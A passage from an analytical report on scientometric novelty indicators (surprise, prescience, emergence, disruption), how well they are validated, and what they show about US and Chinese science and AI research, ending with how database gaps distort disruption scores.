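The surprise of a paper is then the negative logarithm of its proximity:

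surprise(h) = −log proximity(h)

With natural logarithms, as in all the examples here, pairing "image classification" with "neural network" gives a surprise of 0.30, and pairing it with "protein structure" gives 1.97. Salience has dropped out of the formula, so a rare keyword makes a paper surprising only if it is also far from the others. Lockhart and colleagues' diagram of the measure is slightly misleading on this point, because its caption attributes a paper's surprise partly to how little known its concepts are.

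Surprise also depends on the length of the list. Every extra keyword multiplies the proximity by more numbers below 1, so it can raise the surprise but never lower it. Adding "object detection", with a position of (0.85, 0.15), to "image classification" and "neural network" reduces the proximity from 0.74 to 0.615 and raises the surprise from 0.30 to 0.49, even though all three keywords are typical of computer vision papers. For context surprise, the list is the journals and conferences a paper cites, and it tends to be longer for papers with more references. The length of reference lists could therefore distort comparisons between countries, as it could on the disruption index, unless the analyst corrects for it.

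### How well the model predicts

Shi and Evans tested the model on 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. For each year, they fitted it to earlier data only. They then drew 10,000 pairs, each with one combination that appeared that year and one random combination of the same size that did not, and checked whether the real one had the higher expected frequency. The proportion of pairs ranked correctly estimates the AUC (area under the curve), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor.

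| Collection | AUC for content | AUC for context |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Physics papers | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| US patents | 0.95 | 0.83 |

These scores are high, but the test is easy. Most random combinations of medical terms are nonsense, and a model can reject them with little information about where research is going. Shi and Evans acknowledge that telling real papers from random ones is a different task from predicting which papers will appear. The test also used expected frequency, which includes salience, while surprise leaves it out, so part of the accuracy may come from the popularity of the terms. None of the three collections is specific to AI, where vocabulary changes faster than in medicine.

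Better evidence that surprise is meaningful comes from Faculty Opinions, a service on which biologists recommend and tag papers. Papers with high content surprise were especially likely to be tagged "New finding" and "New drug target". Papers with high context surprise were more often tagged "Controversial", "Interesting hypothesis" and "Technical advance". The two kinds of surprise were almost uncorrelated in all three collections, which supports measuring them separately. For example, a 1997 paper on BLAST, a program for searching DNA and protein databases, ranked in the 97th percentile for context surprise because it drew on both computing and biology journals, but only in the 15th percentile for content surprise because its subject matter was familiar.

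Surprising papers also collect more citations. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of cited journals were four times as likely as a random paper to reach the most-cited 10 percent of their year. Those with the most surprising combinations of keywords were twice as likely, and papers at the top on both measures were about five times as likely. Nobel Prize-winning papers in medicine, however, had high content surprise but below-average context surprise. Shi and Evans attribute this to disciplines awarding prizes for advances within their own boundaries.

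But all these papers had passed peer review. If reviewers reject strange papers unless they are unusually good, the published ones will be better than strange research in general. Shi and Evans expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on this filter. The results therefore don't show that a country could gain influence by telling its scientists to combine unrelated subjects.

### Prescience

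A surprising paper may be a dead end. To find the ones that anticipated something, Lockhart and colleagues calculate each paper's surprise twice, once with the positions from its year of publication and once with the positions from two years later. Its prescience is the difference:

prescience = surprise at publication − surprise two years later

In their illustration, one paper's combination has a probability of 10^-20 when the paper appears. They don't give the later probability, but if the combination became common and its probability rose to 0.05, its surprise would fall from 46.1 to 3.0 and the paper's prescience would be about 43. A second paper's combination is obvious both at the start and later, with a probability that goes from 0.63 to 0.61. Its surprise rises slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, so the paper's prescience is about −0.03.

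Content prescience is based on a paper's keywords. Suppose a paper lists "language model" and "robot control" when hardly any other paper has both. If many papers combine the two subjects within two years, the early one has high content prescience. Context prescience is based on the journals and conferences that a paper cites. A paper about cooperation between AI agents might have ordinary keywords but cite AI conferences together with journals on primate behaviour. It has high context prescience if other researchers then start drawing on both literatures.

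Lockhart and colleagues call a paper prescient if it ranks in the top 5 percent of its field, although the caption to their chart of countries' shares gives the threshold as 10 percent. They describe these papers as surprising work that later became routine, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they became routine. It subtracts logarithms, so the score depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. A combination whose probability rises from 10^-20 to 10^-10 scores 23 though it remains practically unheard of, while one that rises from 0.05 to 0.5 has become commonplace but scores only 2.3. A paper's prescience also can't exceed its initial surprise, since surprise is never negative, so the highest scores always go to papers that were extremely improbable at first.

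This makes the measure sensitive to errors in the keywords' estimated positions, which for rare keywords rest on few papers. If the first estimate exaggerates how far apart two keywords are, the second will probably correct it, and a paper that combines them will look prescient even though the field hasn't moved. Some of the most extreme scores probably arise this way. One could check by fitting the model several times to random halves of the literature and seeing whether the same papers score highest.

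### Leadership, luck and timing

Even when a field really has moved towards a paper, the paper may not have caused the move. Lockhart and colleagues allow for this when they write that prescient work became the norm "through leadership or luck". For example, a 2019 paper might have combined the keywords "coronavirus" and "online teaching", a combination that the pandemic had made common by 2021. In AI, a new chip, dataset or commercial product can similarly send thousands of researchers in a direction that someone had already taken. Counting how many of the later papers with the same combination cite the early one would help, because researchers who followed it should usually cite it.

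A laboratory can also raise its own score. If it publishes a prescient-looking paper and then several more on the same subject, the later papers bring the keywords closer together in the model. If the keywords are rare, a small group might publish enough to have this effect. The same problem exists for a whole country, and Lockhart and colleagues address it by retraining the model without one country's papers.

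The two-year interval excludes a lot of original work. Lockhart and colleagues chose it because they wanted to describe current leadership, and a longer interval would have identified only historical cases. They claim only that the scores identify papers two years ahead of their time. Some famous AI research took longer to become influential. In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used ideas from thermodynamics to train a system that generated images. Diffusion models, which developed from that work, became a standard way of making images only after 2020. A two-year measure could easily miss the 2015 paper and give high scores to papers published just before diffusion models became popular.

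Lockhart and colleagues also call prescience a "forward-looking" measure, in contrast to citations and the disruption index. It is forward-looking only in that it rewards papers that anticipated later work. Nobody can calculate it until two years after publication, so at the end of 2026 the newest papers with a score are from 2024 at best. Surprise can be calculated immediately, but it can't distinguish papers that anticipate later work from those that are merely unusual.

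Lockhart and colleagues found that prescience is more strongly related than surprise to a paper's chance of reaching the most-cited 10 percent, for both keywords and cited journals. The gap is widest among the highest-scoring papers. They conclude that impact comes from anticipating where a field will go, not from merely being unusual. But prescience again has the advantage of two more years of information. When a paper becomes popular, people cite it and also write papers with similar keywords, which raises both its citations and its prescience. The correlation may largely reflect this process. A fairer test would compare how well surprise at publication and prescience predict citations received after the second year.

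### Emergence

Emergence identifies papers close to areas that are already gaining momentum. Lockhart and colleagues based it on a network of researchers and ideas, a kind of network that Sourati and Evans (2023) developed in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*. The reasoning is that people connect ideas, so two subjects may be close to being combined if the same people, or their collaborators, know about both. For example, a scientist who has worked with the compound lead titanate is more likely than others to wonder whether it is ferroelectric, meaning that an electric field can reverse its polarization.

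The algorithm works as follows for each year:

1. Take the papers of the past five years and link each paper's authors and keywords.
2. Walk through this network at random, moving from a keyword or author to one of its papers and on to another keyword or author there. Each walk visits 20 points.
3. Give every keyword a position, so that keywords which often occur near each other in the walks end up close together.
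4. Define an area as a keyword and its 24 nearest neighbours, which makes 25 keywords.
5. Rank the areas within each of 19 fields on convergence, growth, prevalence and quality of fit. Average the four ranks, and label the top 1 percent as emerging.
6. Find the average position of each paper's keywords and measure its distance to the nearest emerging area in its own disciplines. The closest 5 percent of papers count as emerging.

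Convergence is the average yearly change in the distances between an area's keywords over three years. If the average distance falls from 0.60 to 0.42, the change is −0.06 a year. Growth is the rate b in the curve ae^(bt) + c, fitted to the central keyword's frequency over five years, where t is the year. If b is 0.69, the ae^(bt) term doubles every year. Prevalence is the keyword's share of all keyword mentions in the field in the current year. It prevents a term that went from one mention to four from ranking as a major trend. Quality of fit, R², measures how closely the curve follows the data, and a value of 1 is a perfect match.

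Lockhart and colleagues write that an emerging area needs high scores on all the main criteria, but averaging ranks doesn't enforce that, because three excellent ranks can make up for a mediocre one. R² is a lenient test here, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass close to most sets of five points. The convergence score is also biased. The 24 neighbours are the keywords closest now, so on average they will have been further apart three years ago even if all keywords move at random. This bias affects every area, so it matters less for ranking, but it means that a negative score alone doesn't prove convergence.

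Lockhart and colleagues report that once two concepts come within a cosine distance of 0.1 (where 0 means they point in the same direction), the chance that new papers combine them rises by more than 800 percent. This supports using concepts' positions in the network to anticipate combinations. It is less clear whether areas labelled as emerging keep growing, as the name implies. The definition includes growth over the past five years, so some of these areas may already be near their peak.

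The thresholds are also relative. The top 1 percent of areas qualify every year, whether science is active or stagnating, so the measure can show which country is closest to those areas but not whether science is more active than before.

### Early papers and well-timed papers

The table shows how emergence and prescience differ, using invented probabilities for three papers that combine language models with robot control. In year 1, almost nobody combines the two subjects. Research on the combination is growing fast by year 3 and has levelled off by year 6.

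| Paper published in | Probability at publication | Probability two years later | Surprise | Prescience | Close to an emerging area? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 13.8 | 9.9 | No |
| Year 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Year 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0 | No |

The paper from year 1 is prescient but not emerging, because no cluster of fast-growing keywords existed when it came out. The paper from year 3 is emerging, but by then the combination was no longer very surprising. The year 3 paper may still be the most useful of the three, because it took up a promising subject early and could build on the first results, while many papers like the one from year 1 lead nowhere.

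A paper can qualify on both measures, for instance by adding an improbable third subject to an area that is growing quickly. A large research community can also push an area over the threshold on its own, because the algorithm counts mentions regardless of who made them. Emergence then partly measures where a country has concentrated its researchers, rather than its ability to foresee what the rest of the world will study.

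### Testing whether the measures detect novelty

Most of the evidence for surprise, prescience and emergence comes from the group that developed them, and much of it consists of correlations with citations. This is common in the field. In *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers design novelty indicators around what is convenient to compute and validate them with weak proxies. They warn that publishing the resulting scores could mislead scholars and policymakers.

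One remedy is to ask experts. The organisers of the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, a competition launched in September 2025, wrote that nobody knew whether the existing measures matched human judgements of novelty, "and so we cannot trust them". They judged the entries against the novelty scores that more than 40,000 experts gave to nearly 38,000 publications, according to RAND's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*. A team from the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich won £300,000 in June 2026, according to *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026). Its method uses AI to reconstruct the state of research before a paper appeared, then scores what the paper added.

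Expert scores are also flawed, because reviewers find it hard to separate novelty from quality. In 2022 and 2023, the AI conference ICLR had its reviewers rate the novelty of each submission. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) selected papers whose reviewers agreed on a very high or very low rating. Among these papers, the rating for technical novelty matched the acceptance decision 93.5 percent of the time. One automatic system, based on a language model, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings, but the correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone, which suggests that the system was measuring overall quality.

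Liu and Zhai tested novelty measures without human scores. They started from three rules that any sensible measure should obey when it compares a paper with other work. The paper's novelty should fall if the other work contains more of the paper's content, rise if the other work is less relevant to the paper, and fall if the other work is more recent. They used AI papers to test ten systems against these rules.

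None of the ten systems did well throughout. The best one measures the distance between a paper and its nearest neighbour in the earlier literature. When Liu and Zhai added an exact copy of the paper to that literature, the system lowered the novelty score almost every time. When they reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them among other papers, it lowered the score only 66 percent of the time. The language-model system that had agreed with the reviewers lowered its score only 28 percent of the time after an exact copy was added.

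Liu and Zhai ran a more realistic test on 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had named an earlier paper that undermined a submission's novelty. When they added that paper to the comparison literature for three of the systems, the submission's novelty score fell in only about a quarter of cases.

The result on time matters most for prescience. A paper should look less novel when compared with later work, which has had a chance to absorb its ideas, than with work from just before it. No system showed this in more than 54 percent of cases, and the nearest-neighbour system, the best overall, did so in only 42 percent. Liu and Zhai suspect that the systems are picking up the period in which papers were written, since vocabulary changes whether or not later researchers take up an idea. They did not test the model of Shi and Evans, which estimates new positions every year and may cope better. The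 test would be worth running on that model, because prescience depends on recognising a paper's ideas in later work.

Language models can read a paper's argument instead of only its keywords, and many AI systems that generate research ideas already use them to judge novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on submissions to ICLR 2026. In one experiment, a model had to choose the more novel of two ideas, one from a highly rated paper whose reviewers had praised its originality and the other generated by an older language model.

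Small changes to the instructions had large effects. One version told the model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing the mention of reviewers lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50 percent, and changed its answer on 55.8 percent of the pairs. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the generated ideas were less novel, and an expert who checked 30 pairs agreed on all of them. The changed answers show instability even if that assumption is wrong, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

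Giving the models more literature helped little. Supplying related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. It sometimes led a model to dismiss a good idea because its parts already existed, even though nobody had combined them. Sternlicht and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, unlimited web searches of the literature that predated the submissions. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.11 below the older Claude Opus 4.6 with five retrieved abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

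## What the measures report about the United States and China

The most detailed comparison of the two countries is a March 2026 study by Lockhart and colleagues. They scored tens of millions of Web of Science papers from 1990 to 2023, across all of science, excluding review articles and non-English papers. For each measure, they took the top 5 percent of papers in each field and calculated every country's share and rate. A paper with authors in several countries counted in full for each of them, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

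Lockhart and colleagues' title sums up their result as China leading scientific trends while the West launches new ones. The claim about China is well supported, because China is ahead on emergence by both share and rate. Whether the West leads in launching trends depends on the kind of prescience and on whether one looks at share or rate. The paper plots nearly all of these results without tables of values, so its most precise results are the years in which one country's line crossed another's.

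### Emergence

Chinese papers had the lowest rate of emergence in 2010, overtook American papers in 2016, and had the highest rate of any country or region by 2018. Japan and South Korea had high rates long before China did, so working close to fast-growing areas is not unique to China.

Lockhart and colleagues calculated shares by counting scientists instead of papers. For each emerging area, they found the ten scientists whose work was closest to it and credited the countries where those scientists worked. Chinese scientists appeared in nearly three times as many areas as American scientists, with four times as many people in each. China's growing workforce explains some of this lead but not its timing. The total number of Chinese authors approached the American total in 2016 and the European Union's in 2019, but within emerging areas Chinese authors had passed both groups about five years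 earlier.

These curves start in 1990 but are less reliable before 2008, when Web of Science began linking individual authors to their institutions. Lockhart and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that their author-based analyses begin in that year.

Murdick and Klavans (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Keeping Pace with the Frontier*. They grouped OpenAlex papers that cite the same earlier work, which produced about 100,000 research communities for each of three overlapping five-year periods between 2014 and 2024, and predicted how many citations per paper each community would receive. For ten national systems, they measured how quickly output was moving into the 10,000 communities with the highest predictions and out of the 10,000 with the lowest, after adjusting for each system's overall growth. India and China ranked at or near the top, and the United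 States and the European Union ranked in the bottom third throughout.

The predictions were fairly accurate. In the first two periods, they explained 67 and 73 percent of the variation between communities in later citations per paper. For 2020 to 2024, Murdick and Klavans had only the predictions, because the later citations had not yet accumulated.

This supports the emergence result well, since the two teams used different databases and drew the boundaries of research areas differently. But Murdick and Klavans measured how quickly countries move into promising communities, not how many papers they already have there. A country that already has many has less need to move, so a low ranking doesn't mean that American researchers are absent from those communities.

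### Disruption

Lockhart and colleagues found that by 2018 China had the largest share of the world's most disruptive 5 percent of papers. That share rose roughly in step with China's total number of papers, while the proportion of China's own papers that ranked in the top 5 percent fell. Scores are complete only through about 2018, because the study counted citations for five years after publication and its main dataset ends in 2023.

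As China's disruption rate fell, its papers became better cited. Its citations per paper were the lowest among the major producers until 2010 and matched the European level by 2016 or 2017. China reached the American level in 2021 according to the main text, but was only close to it according to a figure caption. Indian papers also gained citations but did not become less disruptive.

In the supplement's comparison of databases, the text places China below the United States and the European Union in share of disruptive papers, but the chart's caption places it above them. The caption matches the main results, so the text is probably wrong. But China's share shrinks under stricter thresholds. Its disruptive papers more often rank between the 90th and 95th percentiles than in the top 1 percent.

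Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, found that Chinese papers were becoming more disruptive, not less. They analysed more than 44 million Web of Science papers from 1980 to 2025 and assigned each one to its first author's country. Their measure, persistent disruption, has two parts:

- Reference disruption takes the same approach as the 1D index.
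- Citation disruption applies the same formula to the papers that later cite it. A low score is good, because it means that those papers have not taken its place.

Reference disruption has risen steadily in China since 2000 and converged with Western levels. Chinese papers still lag on citation disruption, though by less than before. Deng and colleagues conclude that Chinese science increasingly contributes original ideas instead of consolidating existing knowledge.

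Longer reference lists tend to lower the standard index and raise 1D, so they could produce both trends without any change in originality. If Chinese lists grew faster than those of other countries, China would decline on Lockhart and colleagues' measure and improve on Deng and colleagues'. Neither team reports correcting for this. The teams also looked at different parts of the distribution, and an average over all papers can rise while fewer papers reach the top 5 percent.

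The reanalysis by Larrègue and Gingras shows that the country chart by Cui and colleagues used data for 2010. Even if the index were valid, the chart could not show where the United States and China stand now.

### Prescience

China produces more content-prescient papers, which are identified by their keywords, than any other country, but at a lower rate than the United States. Lockhart and colleagues found that the leading Asian countries were somewhat below the rest of the world, although China had risen from last to first among them.

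The American advantage is much clearer for context prescience, which uses the journals and conferences a paper cites. China is behind the United States and Europe on share and far behind on rate. The claim that the West launches new trends therefore rests mainly on this measure. For keywords, the claim is true only per paper, and most of the papers that launch new trends come from China.

Lockhart and colleagues suggest that American, British, European and Indian institutions may do more to encourage interdisciplinary work. They also suggest that unusual work may start a trend more easily if it comes from a prestigious country or university. As they acknowledge, prestige can't explain the results for India, which has had the most notable recent rise in context prescience. They didn't test either explanation.

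The threshold also affects the size of the gap. Among papers with high context prescience, Chinese ones cluster between the 90th and 95th percentiles, while American and European ones are unusually common in the top 1 percent. If the main chart uses the 10 percent threshold given in its caption, rather than the 5 percent threshold given in the methods, it makes China look better on context prescience. This pattern is uncertain, because the supplement calls it the opposite of the one for disruption but then describes the two in the same way. The results for content prescience barely change with the threshold.

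A remark in the supplement is harder to reconcile with the main results. Lockhart and colleagues looked at papers whose combinations became less probable after publication, the reverse of prescience. They report that Chinese scholars are overrepresented among these papers and Americans and Europeans are underrepresented, and that the pattern is similar for prescient papers. They conclude that Chinese research "has higher variance". But overrepresentation among prescient papers would put China's rate above the world average, and the main charts show it below the rest of the world on both kinds of prescience.

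### What changed since 2023

The remark matches what members of the same team had reported earlier. James Evans and Jeffrey Lockhart contributed to the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, a year-long project on how the US government could evaluate important technologies. The network published its findings on October 24, 2023, according to its *Report released on securing America's future* (2023). One chapter, *Global Competitiveness*, described the United States as "markedly less focused" on emerging, prescient and disruptive research.

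Evans used almost the same words in an undated two-page summary of the work. The summary adds that Chinese papers were more likely than others to score very high, and also very low, on all three measures, and that China's rise was not due only to having more researchers and papers. The 2023 chapter likewise reports that an above-average proportion of China's papers were ahead of their time. These claims concern how common such papers are within China's output, as well as China's share of all such papers.

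The table compares the 2023 account with the 2026 paper.

| Measure | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | China leads | China leads on share and rate |
| Disruption | China leads and is accelerating | China leads on share, but its rate is falling |
| Prescience | China leads, with an above-average rate | China leads only on share of content prescience, and its rates are below the American ones |

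More recent data can't explain the change, because the charts in the 2023 chapter end in 2019 and the 2026 curves include those same years. Lockhart and colleagues describe the Western lead in prescience as persistent, so they have revised their account of the years up to 2019.

Part of the revision comes from context prescience, a measure on which the United States does best and which appears to have been added later. The 2023 documents describe prescience only as unexpected combinations of technologies and concepts, which corresponds to content prescience. The added measure doesn't explain why the Chinese rate of content prescience went from above average to below. A change of data may be responsible, since the earlier work drew on Microsoft Academic Graph and OpenAlex as well as Web of Science. The 2026 paper lists members of the network in its acknowledgments but doesn't discuss the reversal.

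The reversal also undermines an argument for trusting the indicators. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment took similar trends in measures built from different data as evidence that the measures were detecting something real. In the 2026 paper the measures diverge, and Lockhart and colleagues interpret this as evidence of two different kinds of leadership. If agreement and disagreement both count in the indicators' favour, comparing the measures is a weak test of whether they work. The 2023 chapter described its results as early and recommended checking them against expert assessments, but the 2026 paper includes no such check.

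### Results for AI

The results so far cover science as a whole. Lockhart and colleagues report on AI in one panel of a supplementary chart of six fields. The panel combines AI, machine learning and autonomous systems, and plots share and rate for emergence, disruption and both kinds of prescience. A dashed line marks the 5 percent world average.

They summarise all six fields in one sentence, saying that China leads on emergence in most of them, while the United States keeps an advantage in prescience, particularly in AI and biomedicine. The summary leaves unclear whether China leads on emergence in AI, omits disruption, and doesn't separate share from rate. If the American advantage includes the share of content prescience, AI differs from science as a whole, where China leads on that measure.

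Shaded bands around the curves mark 95 percent confidence intervals, which are wider in smaller fields. For a rate near 5 percent, the interval would extend about 1.4 percentage points on either side for a country with 1,000 papers in a year, and about 0.4 points for one with 10,000. Two countries with 1,000 papers each and rates of 5 and 6 percent would therefore be statistically indistinguishable. The bands cover only this chance variation, not errors in the estimated positions of keywords, which could be larger.

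AlShebli, Memon and colleagues made a more direct count in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (*Scientific Reports*, November 2024), which Evans also co-authored. They assigned each of 5.4 million AI papers from Microsoft Academic Graph to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. The United States produced 25.2 percent of the papers and China 17.7 percent.

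The research team measured each paper's novelty when it appeared, without considering whether later work followed it. They used the z-scores of Uzzi et al., calculated within AI, for context novelty and the keyword model of Shi and Evans for content novelty. The United States and China had the largest shares of the most novel 1 percent of papers on both measures. In recent years China had caught up with the United States on context novelty but was still behind on content novelty. New journals and conferences can make a pair of references look unusual, so the team repeated the context analysis without venues that first appeared after 2015 and found the same broad trends.

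The published text doesn't give percentages for these shares, but the preprint that AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title does. Using an earlier calculation based on cited journals, they credited the United States with 23.2 percent of the most novel 1 percent of AI papers and China with 20.3 percent. Dividing each figure by the country's share of all AI papers gives

United States: 23.2 / 25.2 = 0.92

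China: 20.3 / 17.7 = 1.15

A ratio of 1 means that a country had as many highly novel papers as its output predicts. The United States had the larger share, but a Chinese AI paper was about 25 percent more likely than an American one to be in the most novel group.

An American AI paper was less likely than a Chinese one to be among the most novel, but nearly three times as likely to be among the most cited. American papers made up 43.9 percent of the most-cited 1 percent and Chinese papers 10.9 percent, which are 1.74 and 0.62 times their respective shares of all AI papers. This is direct evidence that citation counts are a poor substitute for a novelty measure when comparing these two countries.

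The novelty ratios are best treated as approximate. They pool two decades in which Chinese research changed enormously. The preprint gives the period as 2000 to 2020 and the published version as 2000 to 2021, but both report 5,399,828 papers, so one of the dates is probably wrong.

The dataset's definition of AI is also very broad, and many of the papers probably come from neighbouring subjects. It averages about 257,000 papers a year, almost as many as Stanford HAI counted for 2024, after years of rapid growth. The data also end before the recent rise of large language models, as AlShebli and colleagues point out.

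Even a well-defined total for AI would combine very different kinds of work. Murdick and Klavans describe a 2018 research community that edited pictures using generative adversarial networks, a type of image-generating system. By 2021 it had split into communities working on subjects such as video compression and biometric security, and different countries were prominent in each. So a country could lead in AI overall and still trail in the part of the field that matters for a given purpose.

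### Unusual references across the sciences

China's rate of unusual references is also high outside AI. In *The geography of novel and atypical research*, Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) applied the method of Uzzi et al. to 38 million journal articles in Microsoft Academic Graph. To compare countries, they used the 26 million articles published from 1990 to 2019 for which at least half the authors had a known institution, and they divided the credit for each article among its authors.

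Ke and colleagues called an article novel if its 10th-percentile z-score was below zero, and atypical if its median z-score was also higher than that of most articles from the same decade. Atypical articles have the mix of unusual and conventional pairs that Uzzi et al. had linked to high citations.

The United States produced more of both the novel and the atypical articles, but China's articles were more likely to be of either kind. American researchers wrote 27.2 percent of all articles, 27.6 percent of novel ones and 29.1 percent of atypical ones. Chinese researchers wrote 8.7, 9.0 and 11.4 percent. Dividing each country's share of novel articles by its share of all articles gives 1.01 for the United States and 1.04 for China. The same ratio for atypical articles is 1.07 for the United States and 1.31 for China.

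The difference between the two countries' shares of novel articles is trivial. Ke and colleagues' counts imply that 38.4 percent of American articles and 39.2 percent of Chinese ones qualified as novel. The gap is statistically significant only because the counts cover millions of articles. A category that includes more than a third of all research is also a poor measure of exceptional originality.

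The gap is larger for atypical articles, which make up 8.6 percent of American articles and 10.5 percent of Chinese ones, but much of it may come from the subjects each country specialises in. In the 2010s, about 15 percent of chemistry articles were atypical, far more than in most fields. American researchers exceeded the world average in every discipline that Ke and colleagues examined. Chinese researchers exceeded it in only a few, mainly computer science and two fields where they publish heavily, materials science and chemistry.

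A country can have a higher rate of atypical articles than another in every subject and still have a lower overall rate. Suppose 15 percent of chemistry articles and 6 percent of all others are atypical. A country with half its articles in chemistry and average rates in every subject has an overall rate of 10.5 percent. A country with a tenth of its articles in chemistry has an overall rate of 7.6 percent, even if its rate in each subject is a tenth higher than average. An overall ratio of 1.31 therefore doesn't show that Chinese researchers in a given field are more adventurous than American ones.

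In computer science, the discipline closest to AI, both countries produced more atypical articles than the world average. American researchers also exceeded the average for novel articles, but Ke and colleagues don't list computer science among the fields where Chinese researchers did. These figures exclude conference papers, which is a serious limitation for AI.

Ke and colleagues and the AlShebli preprint found that Chinese papers cite unusual combinations of journals at least slightly more often than American papers do. Lockhart and colleagues found that Chinese papers score much lower on context prescience. These results are compatible if Chinese researchers combine distant literatures about as often as Americans do, but other researchers take up their combinations less often. That would fit the suggestion that unusual work spreads more easily from prestigious institutions. Differences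 in databases, fields and formulas could also explain why the results differ.

Lockhart and colleagues could help settle this, because they have a surprise score for each paper but do not report the scores by country. If Chinese papers were as surprising as American ones at publication, the gap in prescience would come from what happened afterwards. If they were less surprising, the gap would reflect the choices of Chinese researchers.

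### The results side by side

The table shows which country is ahead in each study. The last column includes averages and ratios as well as rates. For Murdick and Klavans, it gives the speed of movement into promising areas. MAG stands for Microsoft Academic Graph.

| Study | Measure | Field | Database | Attribution | Years | Ahead on share | Ahead on rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockhart and colleagues | Emergence | All science | Web of Science | Any author | 1990–2023 | China | China |
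| Lockhart and colleagues | Disruption | All science | Web of Science | Any author | 1990–2023 | China | Not stated; Chinese rate falling |
| Lockhart and colleagues | Content prescience | All science | Web of Science | Any author | 1990–2023 | China | United States |
| Lockhart and colleagues | Context prescience | All science | Web of Science | Any author | 1990–2023 | United States | United States |
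| Lockhart and colleagues | Prescience, both kinds | AI, machine learning and autonomy | Web of Science | Any author | 2000–2023 | United States, but summary doesn't separate share from rate | United States, with the same caveat |
| National Network for Critical Technology Assessment | Emergence, prescience and disruption | All science and critical technologies | Web of Science, MAG and OpenAlex | Not stated | 2000–2019 | China | China |
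| Murdick and Klavans | Movement into high-impact communities | All science | OpenAlex | Any author | 2014–2024 | Not applicable | China |
| Deng and colleagues | Persistent disruption | All science | Web of Science | First author | 1980–2025 | Not stated | United States, by a shrinking margin |
| AlShebli and colleagues, preprint | Context novelty, top 1 percent | AI | MAG | Last author | 2000–2020 | United States | China |
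| AlShebli and colleagues, published version | Content novelty, top 1 percent | AI | MAG | Last author | 2000–2021 | United States | Not stated |
| Ke and colleagues | Novel references | All science | MAG, journals only | Fractional | 1990–2019 | United States | China, very slightly |
| Ke and colleagues | Atypical references | All science | MAG, journals only | Fractional | 1990–2019 | United States | China |

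## Database coverage: which papers and citations are counted

The studies compared so far used different databases, and no database holds every paper or citation. A missing paper lowers a country's total by one, but a missing citation can cause more error because it changes the scores of papers that are in the database. These gaps are larger for some countries than for others.

### How missing links change a disruption score

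Suppose 10 later papers cite a focal paper but none of its references, 5 cite both the paper and its references, and 25 cite only its references. The focal paper's disruption index is (10 − 5)/40 = 0.125. The table shows how the score changes when a database is missing part of this record.

| What the database loses | n_f | n_b | n_r | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 25 | 0.125 |
| The links from 3 of the n_b papers to the references | 13 | 2 | 25 | 0.275 |
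| The links from 3 of the n_b papers to the focal paper | 10 | 2 | 28 | 0.2 |
| 15 of the papers that cite only the references | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 5 of the papers that cite only the focal paper | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| All of the focal paper's references | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, three incomplete records more than double the score. Each moves a paper from n_b to n_f, which adds 2 to the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. Losing the link to the focal paper instead adds only 1 to the numerator. Gaps can also lower a score, as in the fifth row.

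In the last row, the database has no references for the focal paper, so it can't show whether the citing papers also cite those references. Every citing paper counts towards n_f, and the score is 1, the highest possible. A paper with no recorded references and a single citation would also score 1.

### Papers recorded without references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that such records explain the long decline in disruption that Park, Leahey and Funk had reported in *Nature*. A bug in the plotting software had removed the highest scores from the *Nature* paper's charts of the score distribution. Holst and colleagues restored them and found that 972,161 of the 22.5 million Web of Science papers had a score of exactly 1. When they left those papers out, the decline almost disappeared.

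Holst and colleagues then examined SciSciNet, an open dataset derived from Microsoft Academic Graph. It had 8.9 million papers with a score of 1, and 97 percent of them had no recorded references. They looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have reference lists.

Missing references also inflated disruption scores in computer science. In a collection of 1.68 million computer science papers from 1970 to 2010, 182,398 had the maximum disruption score of 1, and 85 percent of those had no recorded references. That is about 155,000 papers, or 9 percent of the collection. An analyst who selected the most disruptive 5 percent would mostly have selected incomplete records.

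Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that SciSciNet was a poor dataset for the purpose. It included at least 2.8 million editorials, letters, obituaries and similar items, along with children's books by Dr. Seuss, none of which would normally cite anything. Park and colleagues also searched Web of Science for the same 100 papers and found 48, of which 45 had their references properly recorded. More generally, Web of Science had references that SciSciNet lacked in 19.1 percent of cases, while SciSciNet had references that Web of Science lacked in 1.2 percent.

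The decline seems real but smaller than the original charts showed. After excluding papers without references, Park and colleagues still found that average disruption fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When Holst and colleagues controlled for these papers in their own statistical model, the estimated fall in the index shrank from 0.16 to 0.04 but remained statistically significant.

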